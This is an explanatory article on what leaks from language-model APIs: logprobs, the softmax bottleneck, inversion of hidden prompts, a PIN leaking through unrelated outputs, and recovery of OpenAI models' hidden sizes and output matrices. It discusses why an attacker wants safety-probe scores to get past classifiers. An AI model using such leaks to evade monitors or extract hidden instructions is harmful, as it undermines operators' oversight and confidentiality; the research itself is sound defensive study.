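# How much internal state leaks through language model APIs

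## What an API returns and what a probe reads

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and generates text one piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Google run their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text and receive text back. The customer can't see the weights, the numbers the company set in training, or the activations, the numbers the model computes afresh for each input. But the API often provides more than text. A reply can include probabilities, the customer can measure how long it takes to arrive, and the same company may sell services that return training losses or numerical representations of a text. All of these are by-products of the company's private computations and can reveal information about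 those computations.

The traces matter because activations hold information that the finished text may not show. A company's engineers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on those activations to score, for example, how likely a request is to aid a cyberattack. Whether an outsider can get a similar score depends on how much of the model's internal state reaches the customer.

### From prompt to probability

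Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly coincide with words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The model has a fixed vocabulary of V tokens and stores a list of D numbers for each, where D is the hidden size. This list is the starting point for the token's hidden state. A hidden state, written h, is the list of D numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token position.

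The layers then update these lists in order. Each layer computes an update from the hidden states at the current and earlier positions and adds it to the current position's hidden state, which changes the numbers in the list but keeps its length the same. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 126 layers, a hidden size of 16,384 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. For a prompt of a thousand tokens, it computes about two billion hidden-state numbers, none of which appear in the reply.

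After the last layer the model has to get from D numbers to a choice among V tokens. It multiplies the final hidden state, the one just before the output layer, by the output matrix W, a table of weights with V rows and D columns. Row i of the table, written w_i, gives token i a raw score called a logit:

z_i = w_i · h

The dot means that the model multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1:

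p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all V tokens. A logprob is the natural logarithm of such a probability, so

ln p_i = z_i − ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

A token's logprob is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token. The difference between two logprobs therefore equals the difference between the two logits. Softmax removes only the overall level of the logits, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

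The server then draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, after the text "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. If the server draws "all", the model appends it to the text and computes a new distribution, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the answer is complete.

By default, an API returns only the sampled tokens, but some APIs also return logprobs on request. In the Google developer guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) has a model classify the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The model answers "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, compared with −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". These correspond to probabilities of about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%, so the model gave "Neutral" roughly 120 times the probability of "Positive". The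 guide describes a limit of 1 to 20 alternatives per position, and OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a maximum of five, though providers do not offer the feature on every model. Even twenty alternatives are a tiny fraction of a vocabulary that may contain a hundred thousand tokens or more.

### What a probe computes

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It takes a hidden state h and returns

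score = u · h + b

where u is a list of D numbers and b is a single number that shifts the result up or down. The formula has the same shape as the one for a logit. Each row of the output matrix is in effect a probe for one question, whether token i comes next, and a separately trained probe puts a different question to the hidden state by using a different list u.

To train a probe, engineers collect and label examples, such as 1 for a request that seeks help with hacking and 0 for one that does not. They run each example through the model and record the hidden state at a chosen layer. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) maps the score s to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts u and b to move that value towards 1 for positive examples and towards 0 for negative ones. The penalty, called cross-entropy, is −ln σ(s) for a positive example and −ln(1 − σ(s)) for a negative one, averaged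 over the training set. The language model's weights do not change. The operator then sets a threshold and acts on any input that scores above it.

Probes need very little extra computation, because the model has to compute the hidden states anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as a second language model reading every request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put such probes into live versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies linear probes to requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons, and reports that they add effectively no computation per token.

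Researchers have trained probes for many other properties. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for detecting when a model argues deceptively for a wrong answer. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy above 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason at length. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for detecting prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will later process. It measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across eight open models, the probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent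 from the training data.

The same experiments show why hidden states are more informative than text: they can hold information that a model's behaviour does not reflect. On a set of difficult tasks, planted instructions hijacked one of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, in 34.6% of cases, even though a probe could detect the attack from the model's hidden states.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a tool as simple as a linear probe works on a complicated network because of the network's architecture. The output matrix and parts of the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions, can use a hidden state only through linear maps, so anything the model passes on by these routes must lie along directions that stay the same across contexts. They tested this on a small two-layer network for modular division by replacing its linear output layer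 with a nonlinear one. The network still got about 95% of answers right, but a linear probe on its hidden states got only about 20%. In some training runs the network still arranged numbers in an orderly circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded. These results support the claim, but they may not carry over to much larger models such as Gemini.

Probes need few labels. Dong and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.909 on one model with 256 training examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used one to ten positive examples of spam or dishonesty and found that adding hundreds or thousands of ordinary negative examples improved the probes. Hidden states are therefore harder to get than labels. An outsider who obtained them would not have the company's own u and b, but could fit substitutes with modest effort.

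A probe's score can still be wrong about the model. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. Results on deception vary even more. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes that were trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions and tested on strategic deception absent from their training data. It also cites a mean AUROC of 0.376, worse than guessing, on unfamiliar material after the language models had received further reward-based training. In the paper's own experiments, the fault lay with the probe. Truth probes fitted only on compliant cases scored near zero at the final layer, where probes fitted on both compliant and deceptive cases scored 1.000. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception and finds that they differ mainly in their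 training data. A signal that tracks a probe from outside (a "probe-like signal") would have all of these faults too.

### Why an attacker would want the score

Someone trying to get past a safeguard usually sees only whether the model refuses or answers. Two refused requests look the same from outside, even if one scored far above the threshold and the other barely crossed it. Seeing the scores would let that person tell the two apart and see gradual progress.

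Security researchers have long treated seeing a classifier's scores, rather than only its decisions, as a real advantage for an attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides query-based attacks on classifiers into score-based ones, where the attacker receives confidence scores or logits, and decision-based ones, where the attacker receives only the final label. It calls the decision-based setting "more restrictive", but published attacks succeed there too. Much of that literature concerns image classifiers, and a language model's refusal is less clear-cut than an image label. Attackers also don't strictly need a probe's score to beat the probe. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A leaked score would still make such attacks easier, which is reason enough for a company to care about it.

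### Levels of access

With black-box access, a person sees only the output text. Grey-box access adds some numerical by-products, such as logprobs or losses. White-box access also exposes the weights and hidden states.

Other sources define these levels of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines grey-box access as any limited view of a system's inner workings, with "many corresponding shades of grey". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts both hidden activations and logprobs as grey-box, and reserves white-box for full access that includes fine-tuning. NIST classifies attackers by what they know about a system's design and training, so someone who receives scores from an otherwise unknown model is still a black-box attacker. If access is classified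 by what a person can see, a paying customer who requests logprobs already has grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues also point out that logprobs help outside evaluators measure dangerous capabilities with less random variation, so a company that removes them to thwart attackers also makes its auditors' measurements noisier.

Five channels carry information out of a closed model beyond the plain text of its answers:

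- Logprobs, which the API returns with the tokens of a reply.
- Fine-tuning losses. A customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them and reports a loss, typically the average of −ln p over the tokens the model should have produced.
- Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a whole text for purposes such as search. They usually come from a model built for the task and not from the one that writes answers.
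- Latency, the time a reply takes to arrive.
- Streaming. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a page of its API reference, offers each reply either whole or as a sequence of chunks, and someone watching the network can measure the size and timing of encrypted packets without being able to decrypt them.

Latency and streaming are side channels, meaning that the information lies in how the system behaves and not in its intended output.

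### Three kinds of leak

Some leaks from commercial models reveal fixed facts about the model, such as its hidden size or the number format in which the company runs it. Charnock and colleagues list hidden size among the details that an analysis of logprobs can expose. Such facts may interest a competitor, but they are the same for every request, so they do not help anyone tell a request that nearly triggered a safeguard from one that came nowhere near it.

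Other leaks reveal the content of a user's text to an attacker, who may be eavesdropping on the network or have stolen a database of embeddings. These leaks don't help someone testing their own prompts against a safeguard, since they wrote the text themselves. Text can support detection indirectly, through a probe on a different model. Dong and colleagues fed transcripts from other models into Qwen3-8B and found that its probe detected injected instructions about as well as each model's own probe did. That score describes Qwen3-8B's hidden state on the transcript, not the hidden state of the model that wrote it. Providers also withhold some text of their own. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) reported that in 2026 researchers exposed the step-by-step reasoning that leading companies had concealed from customers.

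Only a leak of the model's hidden state on a given input can directly replace a probe, because h is the only part of u · h + b that changes from one input to the next. The layer also matters. Kramár and colleagues take hidden states from the middle of the network, and in Dong and colleagues' tests the most informative layer ranged from the 2nd of 32 in one model to the 38th of 78 in another, with later layers best in several more. Logprobs derive from the final hidden state alone. A property that a probe detects easily in the middle layers may be harder to detect there, although the truth probes scored 1.000 at the final layer. Of the five channels, logprobs are the closest to the hidden state of the model that writes the answer, with only one matrix multiplication and a softmax in between.

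## How output probabilities expose the final hidden state

An API that gave a logprob for every token in the vocabulary would return V numbers at each position, often a hundred thousand or more. The model computes all of them from the D numbers of its final hidden state, using steps simple enough that an outsider with enough logprobs can largely undo them.

### The softmax bottleneck

The vector of logits is z = Wh, where W is the output matrix and h is the final hidden state. Each logit is a weighted sum of the D numbers in h, with different weights for each token. Llama 3.1 405B computes about 128,000 logits from 16,384 hidden-state numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently. Someone who knew W and a suitable set of 16,384 logits could calculate the other 110,000 or so.

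Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) illustrates it with a tiny model in which D is 1 and V is 3. The model's three logits always fall on one straight line in three-dimensional space, because a single number determines all three. The general proof uses the rank of W, which is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix with D columns has a rank of at most D, so the logits lie in a flat region of at most D dimensions inside the V-dimensional space.

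*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) considers a table of outputs with one row for each context. However many contexts it includes, the table of logits has a rank of at most D, the model's hidden dimension, and the table of logprobs has a rank of at most D + 1. Softmax can add only one dimension because converting logits to logprobs just subtracts a constant from each row, though the constant differs between rows.

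Yang and colleagues formalised the bottleneck in 2018 as a limit on quality, because D numbers may be too few to express the next-token distributions of real text. The limit is mild in practice. *Lost in Backpropagation* points out that, in theory, it has no effect on a model that always picks the most likely token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) credits two papers from 2024 with showing that the bottleneck also has security implications, because it leaks information about a model, including its width, through the API.

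*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) defines the final hidden state as the output of the model's last normalisation layer. In a common version of that layer, the model divides every number in the list by the root mean square of the whole list, then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. The division gives every list the same overall magnitude, so the original magnitude is lost before the model multiplies the final hidden state by W, and nobody can work it out from the logits. An engineer with inside access could still measure it before the division.

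### From log-ratios to the hidden state

Because the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between the two logits, a token i and a reference token r give

ln p_i − ln p_r = z_i − z_r = (w_i − w_r) · h

The left side is a log-ratio, the logarithm of p_i / p_r, and involves only numbers that an API could return. The right side is the hidden state multiplied by a fixed list of weights. D such log-ratios, all with the same reference token, together make up the list

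Ah

where A is a D-by-D matrix whose rows are the differences w_i − w_r. This is the theorem that Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*: the probabilities of D + 1 tokens give the final hidden state multiplied by a matrix A. An outsider does not know A, which comes from the secret output matrix. But A is the same for every prompt, as long as the model and the chosen tokens stay the same.

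A model with V = 4 and D = 2 is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its final hidden state is h = (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Logprob minus token 4's logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 25.6% | −1.36 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | 3.5% | −3.36 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 4 | 69.6% | −0.36 | 4 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.3% | −4.36 | 0 |

Subtracting the last logprob from the other three gives back 3, 1 and 4. These equal the logits only because token 4 has a logit of zero. With another reference token, they would all be shifted by the same amount. The third number is the sum of the first two because the third row of W is the sum of the first two rows. So the four probabilities contain only two independent numbers, as many as the hidden state has.

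Here D + 1 = 3, and tokens 1, 2 and 4 are enough to find that Ah = (3, 1), where A has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Someone who knew A could recover h = (2, 1) by taking half the sum and half the difference of 3 and 1. Without A, they would still have (3, 1), which is the same information in different coordinates.

This works only if A is invertible, which requires that no row of A is a weighted sum of the others. If token 2 had the row (2, 2), the two log-ratios would be 3 and 6. Because the second would just be double the first, infinitely many hidden states would fit both. In large vocabularies, some tokens have rows that are nearly weighted sums of other tokens' rows. Nazir and colleagues suspect this is why they got better results from a random set of D + 100 tokens than from the first D tokens in the vocabulary. If a change to h raises every logit by the same amount, all the probabilities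 stay the same, so no choice of tokens can reveal it. Such a change doesn't affect the model's text either.

When A is invertible, any linear readout of h is also a linear readout of Ah, with different weights.

### What a customer still lacks

The theorem covers only the final layer, so Ah contains information from the middle layers, which Google's probes read, only if the model has carried it forward to the end. OpenAI's API also returns logprobs only for the tokens of the reply, so they reflect the hidden states from which the model chose those tokens, not the ones at earlier positions in the prompt.

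To interpret Ah, an outsider would still have to label examples and fit a readout. Without knowing how the company labelled its own examples, the outsider could get scores that disagree with the company's in borderline cases.

The number of logprobs is the larger obstacle. Nazir and colleagues estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, requires about 4,600 per position, and a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B would need 16,385. OpenAI's API allows at most 20, according to its current reference page, and Dong's guide gives the same limit for Gemini. Twenty logprobs yield only 19 log-ratios, and because the 20 most likely tokens change from one prompt to the next, those log-ratios don't share one fixed A.

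Nazir and colleagues assume a more permissive API, in which the logit bias setting lets a customer infer the logprob of any token over many requests. They concede that a provider could easily block this by removing the setting, though legitimate users would lose it too. Some providers have removed it. OpenAI still lists logit bias but warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

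Even the top 20 logprobs can reveal attributes of an input that the user's question did not concern. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested whether probes on the highest final-layer logits could predict such attributes. Given 66 to 82 logits, twice the model's number of layers, the probes did about as well as probes that followed the top two logits through every layer. Both did better than probes on the top two final logits alone, but worse than probes on the hidden states of the best layer. Accuracy fell when the probes used only what a standard API returns, but many attributes remained predictable at better than chance, even with only the top 20 logits and with as few as 100 data points. A probe only slightly better than chance would still be a poor substitute for one on the model's hidden states.

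### Hidden prompts as a measure of content

Reconstructing a prompt is one way to find out how much an exposed hidden state contains. Many companies that build products on a language model put secret instructions before the user's text. Researchers have used these hidden prompts as targets for inversion, the reconstruction of an input from the numbers that a model computed from it. The final hidden state needs only enough information to predict what comes next, so it wouldn't necessarily preserve the prompt's wording.

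Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) were the first to try this with a language model's output probabilities, in *Language Model Inversion*. They first replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts, then checked whether the change still affected the model's next-token probabilities further along in the text. When they compared the probabilities bit by bit at 16-bit precision, differences remained, many of them among unlikely tokens. The difference can shrink to nothing when measured by KL divergence, which depends mostly on the most likely tokens.

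They then trained an inverter, a language model with 222 million parameters that takes a list of probabilities and outputs a guess at the prompt. They trained it on a collection of 2.33 million instructions. The target was Llama 2 7B, an open model, and the inverter received the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary at a single position. It recovered 26.6% of held-out prompts from the same collection word for word, and 23.4% when the target was the chat version of the model. The chat figure fell to 8.2% on requests for code and to 6.6% on Anthropic HH, a set of prompts from research on helpful and harmless assistants. A similar inverter that received the chat model's text instead of its probabilities recovered no prompts exactly.

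In one near miss, the prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The inverter produced a question of the same form about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. It had recovered the structure and topic, but apparently filled in the names from what it had learned about likely questions. An exact-match rate therefore depends on how predictable the prompts are and how well the inverter fills in missing details, as well as on what the probabilities contain.

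Morris and colleagues also found that recovery was poor until the inverter had almost all of the 32,000 probabilities in the distribution. This was probably a weakness of the inverter, because the softmax bottleneck means that a few thousand of those probabilities are enough to determine the hidden state that produced them all.

Nazir and colleagues confirmed this two years later. They gave an inverter of the same type only the log-ratios for about D + 100 tokens from one position, and it recovered prompts at least as often as the earlier method, which used the full distribution. For Llama 2 7B, it recovered 27.0% of held-out prompts exactly, against 26.6% for the earlier method. For the chat version, it recovered 24.3%, against 17.0% for the earlier method in its basic form and 23.4% after tuning for that model.

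The shorter input also made it practical to use many positions. The full method, called PILS, takes log-ratios from a sequence of positions in the model's reply and feeds them to the inverter. The table gives the percentage of hidden prompts that each method recovered exactly.

| Target model and method | Held-out instructions | Code prompts | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, best earlier result | 23.4 | 16.9 | 6.6 |
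| Llama 2 Chat, log-ratios from 1 position | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat, PILS with 32 positions | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat, PILS with 64 positions | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, PILS with 32 positions | 32.6 | 21.6 | 5.1 |

The jump from 17% to 60% on code prompts is the most striking result, but the 60% draws on multiple output positions, so it does not measure the content of one hidden state. A single position gave only 3.2%. A chat model tends to paraphrase its prompt as it answers, so some of the recovered information was in the visible text. In one example, the inverter could identify the prompt word "afraid" only around the point where the model wrote "fear". The probabilities still seem to add a good deal, because the earlier method, which scored 16.9%, used text alone. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap between their scores is only a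 rough guide to how much the probabilities add.

Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert on all three test sets. Nazir and colleagues suggest that its more thorough training in safety and instruction-following is the reason, though they did not test this. The method also did much worse on system messages, the hidden instructions that a real attacker would most want. Its token F1 score, which measures overlap between the original and recovered words from 0 to 100, was 89 on held-out instructions but 38 and 34 on two collections of system messages. Fine-tuning the inverter on 50 examples from each collection raised the system-message scores to 51 and 44.

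An inverter also has to match the model it targets. One trained on Llama 2 7B Chat had an F1 score of only 38 on held-out instructions when applied to Mistral 7B Instruct, which comes from a different developer, while the text-only method reached 61. Inverting a closed model this way would therefore require many training examples from that model, with thousands of logprobs for each position. Nazir and colleagues ran their inverter only on open models, where they could compute the logprobs directly.

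### How much the state contains in principle

The prompts that an inverter fails to recover may still be in the hidden state. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state at the last position. A typical language model is built from smooth functions, so the weight settings that would make two prompts collide form a vanishingly thin set, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Random initial weights have zero probability of landing in that set, and the researchers prove that training by gradient descent does not move them into it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions.

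In principle, the final hidden state identifies the whole prompt. The proof does not cover every real system, because quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory, can break its assumptions. It also guarantees only that different prompts produce different states. The difference might be too small to survive rounding of the logprobs, or might take a form that no linear probe could detect. For example, a prompt's exact wording determines whether it asks for help with hacking, but this may still be hard to read from h.

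Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into a method that recovers prompts exactly, but it requires the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of the prompt, which is far more access than an API customer has. They left recovering the prompt from only the last position's hidden state to future work.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied the same white-box problem using final-layer states from GPT-2, a small open model from 2019. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly in their standard configuration and 97.5% in a slower one that considered more candidate tokens. Most errors were in common function words, and content words were recovered almost perfectly. The earlier method was faster and recovered all 100 prompts in their comparison of the two. Hidden states at every position are therefore about as sensitive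 as the text itself, at least for short prompts and a small model. An API customer has at best Ah from the positions where the model is writing, and lacks both A and the weights.

### Reconstruction from text alone

*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that recovers prompts without logprobs. It assumes black-box access, in which the attacker sees one text response to the hidden prompt and can send the model other requests. The researchers used text generated by the target model to train a second model to predict text backwards, one token at a time. After further training on 400 prompts and their responses, this inverse model could take a response and write a prompt that might have led to it.

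The reported exact-match score was 64.8% on 100 test prompts for the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, and 17% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Exact recovery was much worse on responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the reconstructed prompts were still similar in meaning to the originals.

The token F1 for Qwen3-0.6B is 63.6, slightly below the exact-match score. Under the usual definitions that is impossible, because a prompt recovered in full has a perfect F1. The exact-match score may therefore measure something other than the share of prompts recovered in full. That makes it hard to compare with the results for PILS, as does the different source of the test prompts.

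Because one method recovers prompts from text alone, prompt recovery is a harder measure to interpret. If much of a prompt can be inferred from the response, recovering it from logprobs is weaker evidence that they reveal information found only in the hidden state. Results from a single position are less affected by this problem because the model has not yet generated any text at that point.

### Secrets in unrelated outputs

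A response can also carry traces of information that doesn't appear in its wording. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. The model computes every next-token distribution from its whole context, so the PIN slightly changes how likely it is to pick each number. An observer with a copy of the model can calculate how likely a given list would be under each possible PIN.

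From a single list, the researchers could tell which of five conditions applied (one of four PINs, or no PIN) in 77.2% of trials, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 73% after they discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. With about 20 lists filtered this way for each PIN, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly out of 10,000 possibilities, and their top five guesses included the correct PIN for 36 of the 50.

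The leak depends on the model having some freedom of choice. When the researchers asked for integers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical whatever the PIN, and accuracy dropped to chance. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they told the model to act as if no password existed, and to 44% when they warned it of an audit for leaks, still more than twice chance.

A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, could read the first digit of the PIN from Qwen3-8B's hidden states with 97.8% accuracy as the model started its list of unrelated numbers. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Across all four digits, the best probes averaged roughly 80%. The hidden states thus held the PIN, and a faint trace of it passed through the output probabilities into the sampled text.

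The attack needs an unusual combination of access. The observer sees only text from the conversation that contains the secret, but must also have the model's weights and know the prompt's template, or something close to it. This is possible with a product built on an open model, but not with a closed model behind an API. Scoring Qwen3-8B's lists with a different model worked far less well, and Bhardwaj and colleagues leave a black-box version to future work. Accuracy also varied between models. In a test with seven conditions, where guessing gives 14.3%, it was 68.6% for Qwen3-8B, 59.1% for Phi-3.5-Mini and 44.3% for OLMo-2-7B. The researchers fully recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B.

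## What has been extracted from commercial models' scores

Researchers have also used scores collected from commercial APIs to work out fixed properties of the underlying models, such as the hidden size D. One later result, so far shown only on open models, concerns a number that changes with each input.

### The hidden size and output matrix of OpenAI's models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) were the first to extract precise information about the weights of a commercial language model. They found the hidden sizes of five OpenAI models and recovered the whole output matrix W of two of them, up to an ambiguity that no outsider can remove.

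The hidden size can be worked out from a model's outputs because of the softmax bottleneck. In the small model from the last section, with V = 4 and D = 2, the hidden state (2, 1) gives the logits (3, 1, 4, 0). The hidden state (1, 3) gives (4, −2, 2, 0), and (0, 5) gives (5, −5, 0, 0). The third hidden state is twice the second minus the first, so the third set of logits is too. Any pair of numbers is a weighted sum of (2, 1) and (1, 3), so any further set of logits is a weighted sum of the first two sets. The rank of the collected outputs therefore stops at 2, which is D. With a real model and varied prompts, the rank grows with each new output until it reaches the hidden size, and then stays there.

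Real outputs contain rounding errors, so none of them is exactly a weighted sum of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a table of numbers and measures how much the data vary along each one. The variation is large along the model's own directions and tiny along those that come from rounding, so D is the number of directions before the sharp drop. They tested the method on six open models of known size, and for five of them the estimate was within one of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, because the method counts only the dimensions a model uses, which can be fewer than it has. At normal precision, that model's final hidden states vary in only 757 directions, and the other 11 appear only in more precise arithmetic.

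The same calculation yields the output matrix, but not in its original coordinates. For any invertible D-by-D matrix G,

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

so a model with output matrix WG and hidden state G⁻¹h produces exactly the same logits. In the small example, the hidden state (2, 1) and the rows (1, 1), (1, −1), (2, 0) and (0, 0) give the logits 3, 1, 4 and 0. So do the hidden state (3, 1) and the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). An outsider gets WG for some G and can't tell which.

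More queries cannot recover the exact output matrix. Carlini and colleagues prove that a transformer with a different output matrix can give the same API replies if its other weights are changed to match. In models with a normalisation layer, which fixes the magnitude of the hidden state, this works only if G, the matrix relating the two output matrices, is a rotation or reflection. This restriction leaves about half as many unknown numbers, but they had no efficient way to narrow G down that far.

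The researchers checked each recovered matrix by finding the linear transformation G that brought it closest to the real one, then measuring the remaining error. For OpenAI's ada and babbage models, the typical error per weight was below 0.0007. For comparison, randomly initialised weights had an error of about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
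|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The two matrices cost $16 together. The researchers did not extract the other three, in order to keep those weights secure.

The researchers could get permission in advance for only these five commercial models. OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct but asked them not to publish the figures for the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. It had already retired the other three. The researchers then deleted all the data. They later devised a way to test which of two common types of normalisation layer a model uses. The test showed that ada and babbage use LayerNorm, but the researchers could not apply it to the GPT-3.5 models because they no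 longer had the logprobs.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a blog post about the paper of the same name, gives a timeline. The researchers had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November and notified the affected companies in December. After the usual 90 days, Google and then OpenAI changed their APIs to make the extraction harder, and the researchers published. Anthropic's API was never vulnerable, because the extraction depended on logit bias, which Anthropic did not offer.

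### A second estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness and published at about the same time. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions from a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which they treated as an upper limit on the model's hidden size. Their best guess for the true size was 4,096.

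They gave two reasons for estimating 4,096 rather than the higher measured figure. Designers traditionally choose powers of two, and 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12. Errors can only raise the measured figure, because a corrupted output generally falls outside the space that the model's real outputs occupy and so adds one to the rank. About 500 corrupted outputs among the 6,000 would make a hidden size of 4,096 look like 4,600.

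The first reason is weaker than it looks, since babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536 and GPT-2 XL's is 1,600. The second supports a figure below 4,600, but not 4,096 in particular. OpenAI told Carlini and colleagues whether their figures for two closely related models were right, but those figures remain secret, so nobody else can check the guess against them.

Finlayson and colleagues suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo uses around 7 billion parameters for each token, as most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 do. They added that the total could be much higher if the model has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Hidden size is only a rough guide to a model's scale because it doesn't determine the number of layers.

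### Detecting unannounced changes

Finlayson and colleagues see this kind of leak as useful to customers, who have few other ways to check what a company is running. The D-dimensional space that holds a model's outputs depends on W, so it can identify the model. They tested this on Pythia-70M, a small open model whose developers published many versions saved during training. An output from one version fitted that version's space but not the spaces of the versions saved just before and after it.

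A customer who tracked both the logits and the space could distinguish several kinds of update. If the logits changed but the space did not, the company had not changed W and had probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained other parts of the model. If the space changed too, the company had probably retrained the whole model. The researchers also expect LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes restricted changes to the weights, to leave a recognisable trace, but they left a practical test to future work. The same check could show that a company was selling someone else's open model in breach of its licence, although the company could avoid detection with a little fine-tuning.

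They conclude that the benefits outweigh the harm to providers. Knowing D does not let a competitor copy the output matrix or improve its own model, and customers who can detect changes have more reason to trust the provider.

Later work showed that detecting a change takes far less data. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to a model and compared the average logprobs for the first token of the reply. The logprobs vary a little even when nothing has changed, partly because a server processes each request alongside others, so the test flags only shifts larger than this noise. On five open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring of one model would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on the text of the replies.

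The researchers monitored 189 models and model versions from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. None affected the 19 from OpenAI, and 34 affected open models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. No provider has confirmed any of the changes. Of the four the researchers contacted, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so it could be used alongside the more informative checks that Finlayson and colleagues proposed. Both approaches need logprobs, but only 23% of the working services that Chauvin and colleagues tried on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

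### The number format of the logits

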